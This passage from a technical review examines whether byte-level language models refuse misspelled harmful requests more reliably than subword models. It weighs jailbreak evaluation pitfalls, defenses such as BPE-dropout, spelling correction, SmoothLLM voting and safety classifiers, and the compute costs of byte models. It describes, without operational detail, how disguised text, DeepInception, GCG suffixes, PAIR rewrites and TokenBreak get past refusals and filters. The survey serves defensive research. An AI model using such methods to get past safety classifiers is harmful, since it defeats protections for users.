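| Unchanged requests to Llama 2, up to 100 replies each | 100% | 80% | 50% |

Nguyen and colleagues examined 50 of Vicuna's replies to translated requests, and 31 simply put the request back into English. These replies contained no refusal, so keyword matching counted them as successful attacks. The gap between judges also varied, so subtracting a constant would not correct for it. For DeepInception, an attack that hides the request in layers of fiction, the classifier rated no attempts as successful, while Qwen3-30B rated 37% as successful.

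Misspelled requests could easily produce similar replies, such as a corrected version of the request or a question about what the user meant. This is a particular problem when comparing tokenizers because the two models may misunderstand different numbers of requests. For example, both models might give harmful answers to 20% of altered requests, while the subword model gives irrelevant replies to another 30% and the byte-level model to another 10%. Keyword matching would then report attack success rates of 50% and 30%. The byte-level model would look much safer only because it misunderstood fewer requests.

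The number of attempts also affects the measured success rate. On Vicuna, repeated rewriting of the request succeeded 64% of the time under the Qwen3-30B judge, against 32% for DeepInception. When Nguyen and colleagues gave each method at most five replies to choose from, rewriting succeeded 16% of the time and DeepInception 66%. The change also reduced the number of separate searches the rewriting method ran, so the number of replies may not explain the whole reversal.

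The experiment with unchanged requests is especially relevant to misspellings. Llama 2 gave no harmful replies under any of the three methods when asked each question once. When it was asked up to 100 times in the same words, Qwen3-30B counted at least one reply as harmful for half of the questions. A rough manual check put the figure at 42%. So if one of 100 misspelled versions of a request works, the misspelling may not be the reason. The right baseline is 100 replies to the correctly spelled request, with the same sampling settings.

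These percentages come from three small models and 50 requests, without repeated runs or a formal check of the judges, so they are not good estimates for other models. But the sources of error would affect any comparison of refusals, and byte-level models add a few more.

A fair test would save every reply and give the same replies to every judge. The judge should see the clean version of the request, since it is normally a subword model and might misread the altered one. Length limits should allow both models about the same amount of text, which means roughly four bytes for every token. Zhang and colleagues set their limits this way and reported separately how often each model reached them. A refusal test should likewise report unfinished replies separately. People should also label a sample of replies from each model without knowing which model wrote them, because a judge that is accurate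 on a subword model's replies may make more mistakes on a byte-level model's, and those mistakes could be as large as the difference being measured.

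## Keeping the tokenizer and seeking robustness another way

A developer may be able to keep a model refusing harmful requests that are misspelled without replacing its tokenizer. The options include training a subword model on varied token sequences, correcting the spelling before a prompt reaches the model, and adding a separate classifier to detect harmful requests. Most of these methods cost far less than training a new model, but nearly all the evidence for them comes from tasks other than refusing misspelled requests.

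### Skipping merges at random

One way to vary the token sequences is BPE-dropout, which Provilkov, Emelianenko and Voita (2019), in *BPE-Dropout*, developed for machine translation. Taku Kudo had already proposed training on several segmentations of the same text in 2018, but with a more complicated tokenizer. BPE-dropout keeps the ordinary one and changes only how it splits words during training. Normally the tokenizer applies every merge it can, in order of priority. With BPE-dropout, each round has three steps:

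1. List all the merges that the current pieces allow.
2. Cross each one off the list with probability p, usually 0.1.
3. Apply the remaining merge with the highest priority and start again. If no merge remains, stop.

A merge that the algorithm crosses off in one round can return in the next, so most words still get their normal tokens. The word "lower" from the earlier counting example shows how often they don't. If the tokenizer has learned to merge "l" with "o", "lo" with "w", and "e" with "r", in that order, the six possible segmentations have these probabilities:

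| Segmentation | Probability with p = 0.1 |
|---|---|
| low, er (canonical) | 87.5% |
| low, e, r | 8.1% |
| lo, w, er | 1.6% |
| l, o, w, e, r | 1.0% |
| l, o, w, er | 0.9% |
| lo, w, e, r | 0.9% |

The model therefore receives the same word split in different ways during training. After training, p goes back to 0, so the finished model uses the ordinary tokenizer and runs at about the same speed.

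This practice helps because ordinary BPE rarely gives a model the parts of a common word as separate tokens. A model that has almost always received "doctor" as one token gets little training that connects the piece "doct" with medicine. Provilkov and colleagues found that BPE-dropout gave tokens with similar spellings more similar vectors. With BPE-dropout, 29% of the four-letter sequences in a token's ten nearest neighbours also occurred in the token itself, compared with 18% without it.

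They then tested translation on misspelled text, in which each word had a 10% chance of losing, gaining or changing one character. The scores are in BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Translation | BPE, clean | BPE, misspelled | BPE-dropout, clean | BPE-dropout, misspelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to German | 27.4 | 24.5 | 28.0 | 26.0 |
| German to English | 32.7 | 29.7 | 34.2 | 32.0 |
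| English to French, 4 million sentence pairs | 33.4 | 30.3 | 33.9 | 32.1 |
| English to French, 16 million sentence pairs | 34.4 | 31.2 | 34.8 | 32.9 |

BPE-dropout raised translation scores on misspelled text by 1.6 to 2.3 points, although the training text contained no added misspellings. It also raised scores on clean text by about 0.5 to 1.5 points, so part of the gain was a general improvement in translation. Misspellings lowered scores by about three points for the ordinary models and about two for the BPE-dropout models.

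Niu, Mathur and colleagues (2020) repeated the comparison in *Evaluating Robustness to Input Perturbations for Neural Machine Translation*, mostly with larger training sets. BPE-dropout no longer gave a clear improvement on clean text, but it still helped with artificial errors. In English-to-German translation, the model with BPE-dropout kept 84% of its BLEU score when words were misspelled, compared with 74% for ordinary BPE. When the letter case changed, it kept 88%, compared with 80% for ordinary BPE.

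The advantage disappeared on text that people had written online. BPE-dropout scored 33.4 against 34.2 for ordinary BPE on English posts translated into French, and 31.3 against 31.0 on French restaurant reviews translated into English. Niu and colleagues suggest that the training text may already have contained the common natural misspellings. A real benefit would also have been hard to detect in the posts because they had few errors. Peters and Martins cite an estimate that 2.2% of the English words in that collection are misspelled, compared with 10% in the artificial test.

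The results on natural text are the better guide to accidental typos in harmful requests, and they suggest little benefit. Deliberate misspellings can be closer to the artificial test, because a person can choose forms that are rare in training text.

### Random segmentation in newer models

More recent studies have applied the same idea to language models. Steger and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama model with about a billion parameters on questions about the letters in words, using 10,000 examples with ten random segmentations of each. After ordinary fine-tuning, the model answered 94% of questions correctly with the normal tokens but about 64% with random segmentations. After fine-tuning on random segmentations, this gap nearly disappeared in most versions, and accuracy with the normal tokens stayed about the same.

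They also searched for the segmentation of each question most likely to produce a wrong answer. This reduced the ordinary model's accuracy from 94% to 6%, while the best randomly trained model in the main comparison still scored about 70%. That is a large improvement against an adversary, but the search still caused wrong answers to many questions. A flat byte model has only one segmentation of each question, so there would be no alternatives to search.

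It is less clear when in training to introduce the random segmentations. In Steger and colleagues' experiments with a very small model, using them only in pretraining gave mild protection, and adding them in fine-tuning helped much more. In *Pretraining Language Models with Subword Regularization*, Visser, Grobler and Dunaiski (2026) trained BERT models, which classify text instead of generating it, on small amounts of data. They usually got the best results with BPE-dropout in both stages. When they used it only in fine-tuning and had little data, the models sometimes did worse than with no BPE-dropout. However, they measured accuracy on ordinary tasks, not on altered text.

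BPE-dropout can also make a model predict text less accurately. *Nested Byte-Level Vocabularies Are Cheap to Deploy and Expensive to Share* (2026) measured prediction error in bits per byte, where lower is better. It found that a model trained with BPE-dropout did 1.40% worse than one trained on a single fixed segmentation when both used their normal vocabulary. With a vocabulary limit of 2,048, the BPE-dropout model did much better, at 1.93 bits per byte against 2.37.

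No published work appears to have tested random segmentation in safety training. It would be easy to try, because segmenting a request differently changes neither its letters nor the correct response. The amount of data is also realistic, since CoCoNot alone supplies about as many safety examples as Steger and colleagues used. The main danger is that models would start refusing benign requests too, as some did when Li and colleagues fine-tuned them on fragmented prompts. Splitting harmful and harmless requests at the same rate would at least keep models from learning to treat fragmentation as a sign of harm.

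Random segmentation never produces a wrong letter, but developers can add misspelled text to the training data to cover such errors. Peters and Martins note that earlier studies disagree on whether training with artificial errors helps with natural ones, and that too many errors can reduce performance on clean text. In safety training, a wrong letter can also change which response is correct, as when "bomb" becomes "comb", so someone would have to check the altered examples.

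### Robustness without special training

Large models may need less of this help. In the translation tests by Peters and Martins, the newer systems handled swapped letters far better than the older OPUS system, and results were similar for other errors. Repeating a letter in every word would lower the quality of English-to-French translation by an estimated 47 points for OPUS, compared with 3.6 for NLLB, 2.9 for Tower and 1.3 for GPT-3.5.

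The improvement also holds for natural errors. Peters and Martins translated social media posts from English into German, once as written and once after people corrected them. Correcting the posts raised the estimated translation quality by 6.5 points for OPUS, but only 2.7 for NLLB, 1.7 for Tower and 1.2 for GPT-3.5.

Later evidence supports an effect of scale. Larger models usually handled misspelled text better in both TokSuite and the math tests by Zhuo and colleagues, but even the best of them failed when typos were very heavy. Other factors matter too, since translation systems of similar size responded very differently to noise.

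Safety training may not benefit from greater scale in the same way that comprehension does. Li and colleagues could reverse the start of most refusals in models that read ordinary typos fairly well. Greater scale could therefore let a model understand misspelled text without reading bytes and still leave its refusals weak.

### Correcting the spelling first

A spelling corrector works on the text before it reaches the model. Peters and Martins tested a small one, JamSpell, which considers only three words at a time and can process more than 10,000 tokens per second on a laptop. They also tested a much slower one with 1.2 billion parameters, which they built from the language model mT5.

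The larger corrector improved OPUS by more than 40 points when at least half of the words contained artificial errors. NLLB and Tower gained less, and GPT-3.5 became slightly worse. Correcting clean text lowered scores by at most 0.11 points with the larger corrector and by less than half a point with JamSpell.

On real Reddit posts, however, both correctors lowered the average score of every system by at least one point. With Tower, the larger corrector improved 29% of the translations but made 35% worse. Both correctors were trained on other kinds of text, and the posts may have contained too few errors for the fixes to make up for the mistakes the correctors introduced.

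Correction could help safety in a way that these translation scores don't measure. If it turns "doctro" back into "doctor", the model receives the familiar token, which resegmentation and byte-probability methods can't achieve. A misspelled harmful request would then look like the examples in safety training. A developer could limit the side effects by using the corrected text only to decide whether to refuse, and answering the original. But a corrector can't restore every deliberate respelling, and a wrong correction could make a harmless request look harmful.

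### Taking a vote over altered prompts

Some defenses alter the prompt further instead of repairing it. Their main target is a kind of jailbreak that adds a string of apparently meaningless characters to a harmful request. An algorithm optimizes the string until the model complies. Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023), in *SmoothLLM*, found that these strings usually stop working when someone changes a small share of their characters. Their defense makes use of this:

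1. Make N copies of the prompt and randomly alter q% of the characters in each.
2. Have the model answer every copy.
3. Judge which answers are harmful, take a majority vote, and return one of the answers on the winning side.

Without the defense, an attack algorithm called GCG succeeded against Vicuna 98% of the time and against Llama 2 about half the time. With more than six copies and randomly replaced characters, both rates fell below 1%. Even two copies, with 10% of the characters replaced, reduced the rates to 13.9% and 3.1%.

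The benefit of voting follows from a short calculation. Let α be the probability that one altered copy fails to produce a harmful answer. If the copies are independent and a tie counts as safe, then

P(attack blocked) = the sum of C(N, t) × α^t × (1 − α)^(N − t) for all t from N/2 (rounded up) to N,

where C(N, t) is the number of ways to choose t of the N copies. With ten copies, an α of 0.8 blocks the attack 99% of the time. An α of 0.6 blocks it 83% of the time, and an α of 0.4 only 37%. Voting strengthens a defense that works on most copies and weakens one that fails on most of them.

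To estimate α, Robey and colleagues assume that a string is "k-unstable", meaning that the attack fails exactly when at least k of its characters have changed. Their experiments used subword models, so the effect on byte models is an inference. A changed character usually disturbs less of the input in a flat byte model than in a subword model. If a byte-level model responded to a slightly damaged string much as it did to the original, k would be larger and α smaller, so the same vote would block fewer attacks.

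This may not ruin the defense, for two reasons. First, a model tolerates typos by recognizing the intended word, and an optimized string has no intended words to recover, so the string could be just as fragile in bytes. Second, a model that reads noisy text well would let the developer alter more characters. Subword models lose accuracy when characters are altered. With 5% of characters altered and 20 copies, Llama 2's accuracy on PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, fell from 76.7% to 70.3%. Robey and colleagues describe a variant in which the model answers the unaltered prompt if the vote finds no attack, which avoided the loss on a test of following instructions.

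Voting does little to correct misspelled words. Suppose a request contains one wrong letter, and the defense replaces 10% of the characters in each copy with random choices from a set of 100. The chance that a given copy gets the right letter back is 0.1 × 0.01, or one in a thousand. The defense also adds about ten new errors to a 100-character request, which could further weaken the model's refusal. A byte-level model might have an advantage here. If its refusals survived typos, it would refuse more copies of a harmful request, and voting would make the result more reliable.

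The defense is also weaker against jailbreaks in ordinary language. It halved the success rate of PAIR, which rewrites a request in plain words, on Vicuna and GPT-4. *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (2024) describes this protection as moderate and not worth the loss of normal performance. It instead proposes changes that preserve the prompt's meaning. Paraphrasing, which Robey and colleagues also suggest, would probably work better than random edits on misspelled requests, because a paraphrase normally uses standard spelling.

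### A separate classifier

A safety classifier scores a request but does not answer it. It can be much smaller than the chat model and use a different tokenizer. The choice of tokenizer may matter. Schulz, Yeung and Evans (2025) found in *TokenBreak* that altered text could get past classifiers with BPE or WordPiece tokenizers but not those with Unigram, which chooses the most probable split of each word. This result, like TokenMonster's low sensitivity to noise, suggests that a different subword tokenizer might provide some of the benefit that people expect from bytes.

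A byte-level classifier has also been in public use for years. Google's Jigsaw unit runs Perspective API, which scores online comments for toxicity. *A New Generation of Perspective API* (Lees, Sorensen and colleagues, 2022) describes the service's newer model as a character-level transformer, but its input is UTF-8 bytes. At each position, the model scores blocks of one to four bytes and mixes their vectors according to the scores. It then halves the sequence length by averaging. A typo can change the mixture gradually, whereas in the patch-based models described earlier it may add or remove a whole boundary.

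To test disguised text, Lees and colleagues replaced up to 50% of the letters in English comments with substitutes that people can still read, such as "4" or "@" for "a". They measured AUC, the probability that a classifier scores a randomly chosen toxic comment higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives an AUC of 50%, and a perfect ranking gives 100%.

All the classifiers did about equally well on clean comments and worse as the disguise became heavier. The byte-level model, with 102 million parameters, did best at every level of disguise. The other classifiers included mT5-small, a subword model with 148 million parameters. After both were trained on comments with 30% of the letters disguised, the byte-level model recovered fully, to 86.0%, while mT5-small reached 84.5%, about two points below its score on clean text.

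This is closer to a safety decision than the comprehension tests are, and the byte-level model did better. But its remaining advantage was only 1.5 points, and training on disguised text evidently closed most of the gap for the subword model. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of bytes, because the byte-level model was pretrained partly on billions of online comments and mT5 was not. Another subword model was also pretrained on comments and still did worse on disguised text, so the training data is less likely to explain the whole difference.

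Jigsaw began using a larger version of the byte-level model, with 268 million parameters, for ten languages in December 2021. The service's last day will be December 31, 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, which offers no direct help with moving to a replacement. Jigsaw attributes the closure to lower demand for a standalone tool, so it is not evidence that reading bytes failed. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) discusses what the closure means for researchers who relied on the service to measure toxicity, including in the output of language models.

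### A byte-level filter in front of a subword model

A developer could combine the two approaches by training a small byte-level classifier to detect harmful requests and placing it in front of an ordinary chat model. Perspective's toxicity scores would not be enough, because a request for dangerous instructions can be polite, but the size of its model helps estimate how much computation such a classifier would need. The model has 102 million parameters, about 1% as many as a chat model with 8 billion. It takes one step for every two bytes, or roughly two steps for each subword token of English, so it would use less than 3% as much computation as the chat model to read a prompt. In load tests, the smaller Perspective model handled 1,000 requests per second on a single chip, with a typical delay of 45 milliseconds.

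The weakness of this arrangement is that the filter and the chat model may read the same text differently. If the filter recognizes a harmful request that the chat model can't understand, blocking it does little damage. The dangerous case is a request that the filter misses and the chat model understands. For altered harmful requests,

harmful answers = share the filter misses × share of the missed requests that the chat model answers.

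Suppose the filter misses 20% of altered harmful requests. If the chat model answers 30% of those harmfully, 6% of all the altered requests get a harmful answer. If the filter and the chat model tend to fail on the same requests, the chat model might answer 80% of the missed ones harmfully, which would raise the total to 16%. Using bytes in one and subwords in the other might make such shared failures less common, but both would still have trouble with kinds of alteration absent from their safety training.

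A small filter has also learned much less than a large chat model, so it may not recognize a rare language, an encoded message or a heavily scrambled sentence that the chat model can interpret. This is another case of mismatched generalization, but between two models instead of two stages of training. Training the filter on disguised text would reduce the mismatch, as would giving both models the same normalized text.

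False alarms limit how strict the filter can be. If one message in 1,000 is harmful and the filter wrongly flags 1% of harmless messages, it will flag about ten harmless messages for every harmful one. People who type badly could be affected most if the filter learned to associate misspellings with harm. Sending flagged messages to a larger classifier, instead of blocking them at once, would avoid many of these errors and add little computation, because most messages would skip the second check.

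A provider can also run a classifier on the chat model's replies. Instruction-tuned models usually answer in normal spelling even when the prompt is altered, so the classifier would mostly process the kind of text it handles best, whichever tokenizer it has. But a user could also ask for the reply in disguised spelling, and the classifier would then have to handle altered text. Like the filter on requests, this classifier protects only a model that the provider hosts.

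## What byte-level models cost in compute and ability

A flat byte model needs about four times as much computation as a subword model of the same size to read or write an English text. Patch-based models avoid most of this extra computation, and in some controlled experiments they do better than subword models that use the same amount of computation. Byte models converted from subword models keep most of their ability but have some problems that subword models don't have when writing text.

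### Four steps instead of one

English text averages about 4.4 bytes per token with Llama 3's tokenizer, according to Pagnoni and colleagues. Zhang and colleagues, who converted the 27-billion-parameter Qwen model, give 4.35 for Qwen's tokenizer and 3.84 for Chinese. An English document of 1,000 tokens therefore takes a flat byte model about 4,400 steps. The extra length affects three quantities differently:

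| | Subword model | Flat byte model | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps to process the document | 1,000 | 4,400 | 4.4 |
| Positions that each attention layer keeps in memory | 1,000 | 4,400 | 4.4 |
| Pairs of positions that each attention layer compares | about 500,000 | about 9.7 million | 19 |

The last figure is so large because attention compares each position with all the earlier ones. In short texts, these comparisons are a small share of the compute, and the total rises by about 4.4 times. Their share grows as the text gets longer.

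Some models limit this growth. In Qwen3.8-27B, only 16 of the 64 layers use full attention, and the other 48 keep a fixed-size summary of the text. But a byte-level model with this design would still have to run every layer once per byte.

Removing the vocabulary saves a little computation, because the model no longer scores Qwen's 248,320 entries at every step. The conversion shrank the input and output tables from 1.27 billion parameters each to about 2 million, which reduced the language model from 26.9 to 24.4 billion parameters. The input table is only a lookup and takes almost no computation, so each step needs only about 5% less. Reading English in bytes therefore takes roughly 4.1 times the original computation, down from 4.35 times. Small models save a larger share, because the vocabulary accounts for more of their parameters.

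### What patches save

In a patch-based model, only the small encoder and decoder run once per byte. The cost is roughly

cost per byte = cost of encoder and decoder + (cost of one main-network step / bytes per patch).

The scratchpad experiments of Zheng and colleagues provide numbers for this formula. Their models with fixed patches of 4, 8 and 16 bytes needed 3.1, 4.5 and 5.7 times less computation per byte than a flat byte model. These figures fit a relative computation per byte of about 0.12 + 0.80 / (bytes per patch). Going from 4 to 8 bytes cuts computation by almost a third, and going from 8 to 16 cuts it by about a fifth. Even very large patches could not reduce it much more than eightfold, because the encoder and decoder still process every byte.

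A developer can use the saved compute for a larger main network. For the same computation per byte, Pagnoni and colleagues could train a subword model with 3.9 billion parameters or a BLT with 6.6 billion and patches of 8 bytes. The subword models were better when trained on less data. The BLT models overtook them at about a trillion bytes, 2.5 times the amount of data that makes the best use of training compute for a subword model of that size. Developers often train well beyond that point to get a better model that still takes little compute to run.

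Subword models have less room for this because longer tokens require a larger vocabulary. Llama 3's tokens average 0.7 bytes longer than Llama 2's, but its table of token vectors is four times as large. When Minixhofer and colleagues enlarged the vocabulary of a subword model with a billion parameters, they found that somewhere between 200,000 and 400,000 entries, scoring all the entries began to take more compute than the longer tokens saved.

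BLT can need more memory, however, because it stores large tables of vectors for short runs of bytes. Minixhofer and colleagues count 4.5 billion parameters in the released model called BLT 1B and 10.6 billion in BLT 7B. Looking up vectors in the tables takes little computation.

### Quality for the same computation

Hwang and colleagues trained byte-level and subword models on the same text with nearly the same computation per byte. The table shows their average accuracy on seven benchmarks of language understanding and common sense. The sizes in the table are those of the subword models.

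| Model | 760 million parameters | 1.3 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Subword | 53.3% | 55.5% |
| Flat byte, attention layers | 44.1% | not trained |
| Flat byte, Mamba layers | 44.3% | not trained |
| SpaceByte++ | 53.6% | 56.1% |
| H-Net, one stage | 53.6% | 56.2% |
| H-Net, two stages | 55.5% | 58.2% |

The flat byte models scored about nine points lower than the subword model. They had to be much smaller to stay within the same compute budget. Replacing attention with Mamba layers, which need less computation for long sequences, hardly helped. Another flat byte model used more than twice the computation and still scored 44.3%.

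Grouping bytes into patches let byte-level models match subword models. The smaller two-stage H-Net scored as well as the larger subword model, which used about 60% more computation per byte. At the larger size, the subword model predicted text better at first, but the two-stage H-Net overtook it after about 30 billion bytes of training data and the one-stage version after 100 billion.

The researchers' way of counting operations slightly favours the byte-level models. It counts the subword model's lookup of token vectors as a full multiplication, although the lookup takes almost no computation. Minixhofer and colleagues calculate that this overstates the subword model's computation by up to 25% with a vocabulary of 128,256 entries. Hwang and colleagues' English experiments used GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 entries, for which the same formula gives about 9%. That is too small to explain how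 H-Net matched a model with a 60% larger compute budget.

The quality of the subword model matters more, because a weak one can make a byte-level model look better than it is. Dang and colleagues report that their 1.3-billion-parameter version of H-Net scored 51.7% on seven benchmarks, while a 1.5-billion-parameter subword model scored 48.5%. Hwang and colleagues' smaller subword model scored 53.3% on the same benchmarks after training on the same collection of web pages.

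Pagnoni and colleagues compared models with 8 billion parameters and the same amount of training compute. They averaged scores on five tests of knowledge and common sense and two of programming.

| | Subword, Llama 3 tokenizer | BLT, patches at spaces | BLT, patches by entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of seven tests | 60.0% | 58.0% | 61.1% |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 58.1% | 54.8% | 57.4% |
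| HumanEval (programming) | 31.1% | 27.4% | 35.4% |
| Average bytes per token or patch | 4.4 | 6.1 | 4.5 |

BLT with entropy patches scored higher on four of the seven tests, but more than half of its lead in the average comes from HumanEval. The 4.3-point difference there amounts to about seven of only 164 problems. Pagnoni and colleagues also lowered the entropy threshold after training, which improved the scores but required extra steps. So the two models are about equal in quality, and the subword model may have used slightly less compute during the tests.

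Zheng and colleagues instead trained all their models on the same data, about 400 billion bytes, and let the computation vary. Each model has about 2 billion parameters. This table shows computation relative to the subword model. A scratchpad is an extra, temporary step of the main network inside a patch.

| Model | Computation per byte, general text | Eight language tests | Computation per byte, MBPP | MBPP (programming) |
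|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subword | 1.0 | 55.9% | 1.0 | 23.3% |
| Flat byte | 4.1 | 54.1% | 3.1 | 26.3% |
| SpaceByte | 1.0 | 54.5% | 0.8 | 26.5% |
| SpaceByte with scratchpads | 1.5 | 56.2% | 1.1 | 30.3% |
| 8-byte patches with scratchpads | 1.6 | 53.8% | 1.0 | 32.1% |

The byte-level models showed no clear advantage over the subword model on ordinary language. SpaceByte with scratchpads scored 0.3 points higher but used 50% more computation, and so small a lead could easily be due to chance because Zheng and colleagues trained each model only once. On programming, the byte-level models were clearly better with about the same computation. The model with 8-byte patches also needed only about a third as much attention memory in its main network as the subword model. The flat byte model had the best average rank at predicting text in 200 languages, while the subword model did poorly.

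Bytes therefore seem to help most with code and with languages that the tokenizer handles badly. For English prose, a good patch-based model uses about as much compute as a subword model and performs about as well. These models are small by current standards, and the researchers calculated the compute rather than measuring how fast the models run.

### A converted model with patches

Conversion lets a developer start from a strong subword model, so it needs far less training. Minixhofer and colleagues made Bolmo 7B from Olmo 3 7B with about 49 billion tokens of further training, compared with the trillions used in pretraining. This table compares it with Olmo 3 and with byte-level models that other groups trained from scratch:

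| | Olmo 3 7B (subword) | Bolmo 7B | Aleph Alpha 7B | EvaByte 6.5B | BLT 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math | 55.3 | 48.9 | 35.8 | 27.0 | 15.7 |
| Code | 39.5 | 40.7 | 36.9 | 31.2 | 31.6 |
| Multiple choice, science | 66.3 | 65.5 | 62.1 | 54.0 | 49.0 |
| Multiple choice, other | 77.7 | 75.8 | 66.5 | 63.8 | 56.6 |
| Other questions and text completion | 72.4 | 70.9 | 71.3 | 41.4 | 68.4 |

Bolmo scores well above most of the other byte-level models, but their training data differed too much to credit conversion alone. Compared with Olmo 3, it lost 6.4 points in math and less than two points in the question categories. Minixhofer and colleagues attribute most of the remaining gap to continued training itself rather than to the change to bytes. A gentler training method might therefore recover some of the loss.

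Bolmo's higher code score includes several tests that count both how often a model's first attempt works and how often at least one of 16 attempts works. On HumanEval, Bolmo's first attempt succeeded 40.6% of the time, compared with 49.0% for Olmo 3. With 16 attempts, Bolmo solved 74.7% of the problems and Olmo 3 solved 71.1%. Bolmo's attempts evidently varied more, but someone who uses only the first answer would often be better off with Olmo 3.

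Bolmo is also slightly slower. On an H100 processor handling one request at a time, it wrote about 125 bytes per second, compared with 150 for Olmo 3. It read a 72,000-byte prompt in about 1 second, while Olmo 3 took about 0.8 seconds. Bolmo would become faster than Olmo 3 at about 6.6 bytes per patch, but longer patches gradually reduce its accuracy.

Minixhofer and colleagues did not measure performance when many requests are processed together, as a commercial service normally does. They describe this as harder for patch-based models, because the same number of patches can contain very different numbers of bytes. They also found that the number of operations per byte predicts writing speed poorly, explaining only about 65% of the variation among the designs they tried. Models that used equal numbers of operations in the earlier experiments therefore may not cost the same to run.

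### A converted model without patches

Zhang and colleagues converted a larger and more recent model to read single bytes. The training took 178.6 hours on eight H200 processors, or about 1,430 GPU-hours. Producing the training conversations took about 2,190 more, including an estimate for outside services. The total of roughly 3,600 GPU-hours is small compared with the compute needed to train a model of this size from scratch.

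Most abilities survived:

| Test | Original, without thinking | Bytes, without thinking | Original, with thinking | Bytes, with thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school math) | 96.4 | 96.0 | 97.0 | 93.0 |
| MATH-500 (harder math) | 92.8 | 93.6 | 94.0 | 95.4 |
| HumanEval+ (programming) | 92.7 | 90.2 | 90.2 | 88.4 |
| MMLU-Pro (general knowledge) | 79.4 | 78.1 | 80.1 | 78.8 |
| C-Eval (Chinese exams) | 88.1 | 83.4 | 89.9 | 85.4 |

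The differences on MATH-500, HumanEval+ and MMLU-Pro are within the statistical uncertainty, as is the one on GSM8K without thinking, but there could still be moderate losses. For HumanEval+ without thinking, the uncertainty ranges from a loss of 6.7 points to a gain of 1.8. The losses on C-Eval, and on GSM8K with thinking, are too large for the choice of questions to explain. Without thinking, the byte-level version also followed instructions less reliably on IFEval.

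The byte-level version also lost some knowledge about Chinese characters. Its accuracy fell from 96.5% to 57.5% at finding a character with the same pronunciation, and from 63% to 47% at counting a character's strokes. Thinking did not restore this knowledge. The original model had often stored such facts with a single token, and the byte-level version had to learn to connect them with a sequence of three bytes.

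The largest cost is speed. Zhang and colleagues ran both models on the same graphics card, with the same software:

| | Original | Byte-level version | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps per second | 22.9 | 24.3 | 1.06 |
| English characters per second | 115.4 | 24.3 | 0.21 |
| Chinese characters per second | 33.1 | 7.7 | 0.23 |
| English characters per second, 16 requests at once | 1,441 | 332 | 0.23 |
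| Seconds to read a 65,536-byte Chinese prompt | 4.52 | 29.57 | 6.5 |

Each step takes about the same time in both models, but the byte-level version produces much less text per step, so an English answer of 1,000 characters takes it about 41 seconds, compared with about 9 for the original. The byte-level version also took 6.5 times as long to read the long prompt, although the prompt had only about 3.2 times as many bytes as tokens. Zhang and colleagues attribute the rest of the slowdown to software not yet tuned for byte input, so better engineering could reduce it.

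A draft head, a small extra layer that proposes the next several bytes, can recover much of the lost writing speed. The full model checks the proposed bytes in a single pass and keeps those before the first one it rejects. The method works well for bytes because many are easy to guess, such as the later bytes of a Chinese character.

Zhang and colleagues trained a draft head that proposes eight bytes at a time. The model and its draft head didn't fit in the 48 gigabytes of memory on the card in the table, so they tested them on other hardware. There, the model accepted about 5.7 bytes per round and wrote 3.3 times faster for a single request, or 1.8 times faster with 16 requests at once. They estimate that this would bring the byte-level version to 70 or 80% of the original's speed for one request and about 40% for 16. However, the estimate compares a byte-level model with a draft head to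 a subword model without one, and subword models can use draft heads too. A draft head also wouldn't speed up the reading of long prompts.

### Failures that come from writing in bytes

The converted Qwen sometimes wrote until it reached the length limit, especially under greedy decoding. In an earlier pilot model, 34 of 198 responses to difficult science questions reached the limit without giving an answer, while the subword model it came from had no such failures. About half of the runaway responses were loops of repeated characters, and the rest were chains of thought that kept reconsidering the problem. A byte-level model makes several predictions per word, each of which can start a loop, and greedy decoding has no randomness to break out of it.

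Random sampling reduced the 34 failures to 24 and raised accuracy from 54.0% to 60.6%. Zhang and colleagues also added a decoding guard, a program that can block or force certain bytes and that ends the thinking or the answer once either reaches a set length. In another test, on a pilot model, different versions of the guard raised completed answers from 126 to all 198, but correct answers stayed at 120 because the guard can't supply reasoning that the model has failed to do. The original subword model got 170 correct.

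A byte-level model can also produce bytes that don't form a valid character. Most Chinese characters take three bytes, and random sampling can choose a wrong one partway through. A guard can prevent this by allowing only the bytes that UTF-8 permits at each point, but it can't prevent errors that produce a different valid character.

Even this simple rule caused trouble. A common optimization in serving software prepares the next step before the previous one has finished, so the guard received each byte one step late. It blocked the correct bytes and turned almost all the Chinese output into error symbols. For a time, Zhang and colleagues thought the model had failed to learn Chinese, but turning the optimization off solved the problem.

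A standard way to reduce repetition doesn't work for byte-level models. Many systems lower the score of each token that has already appeared, which discourages a subword model from repeating words. But a byte-level model uses nearly all the common letters within a few sentences, so the penalty lowers all their scores and hardly changes which letter the model picks.

The guard therefore has to detect repeated sequences. An early version blocked any byte that would continue a repetition, but it was active in 41% of steps because ordinary English and code often repeat short sequences. This version improved accuracy on the science questions when the model used thinking, but reduced it from 60.6% to 53.0% without thinking. The later version intervenes only after repetition has continued for 1,024 steps.

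None of this stopped the converted model from repeating itself. In 46% of its answers, at least one sequence of eight units appeared more than once, compared with 6% and 13% for two other models on the same prompts. The additional training described earlier reduced repetition but made the model worse at math or made it almost stop thinking.

These problems may be less severe in other byte-level models. Zhang and colleagues converted their model with relatively little training and did no byte-level post-training on the version they evaluated. On the main benchmarks with thinking enabled, that version reached the length limit no more often than the original model did.

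### Who uses byte-level models

Around the start of 2026, Minixhofer and colleagues wrote that all leading language models still used only subword tokens. It is unclear whether any leading laboratory has deployed a byte-level chat model since then, because developers of closed models often don't describe how their models read text. At least one major family still used a tokenizer in August 2026, when Qwen3.8 came out with one of the largest vocabularies mentioned here.

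Large companies have continued to study byte-level models. Meta developed BLT, and Google DeepMind ran the scratchpad experiments. Google's Perspective API has used a byte-level model for years, but only to classify comments. Aleph Alpha's chat models can be downloaded, although the company is much smaller than the leading laboratories.

Minixhofer and colleagues suggest that adoption has been slow because researchers usually compare byte-level and subword models trained from scratch, while the best subword models keep improving through better data, designs and post-training. A byte-level project would need a very large investment to keep up. Conversion avoids much of that expense, but the speed results show that the serving software also has to improve.

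### What else the same compute could buy

A developer who cares only about refusals should compare byte input with other uses of the same budget. None of these studies of byte-level models makes that comparison, and possibly no one has.

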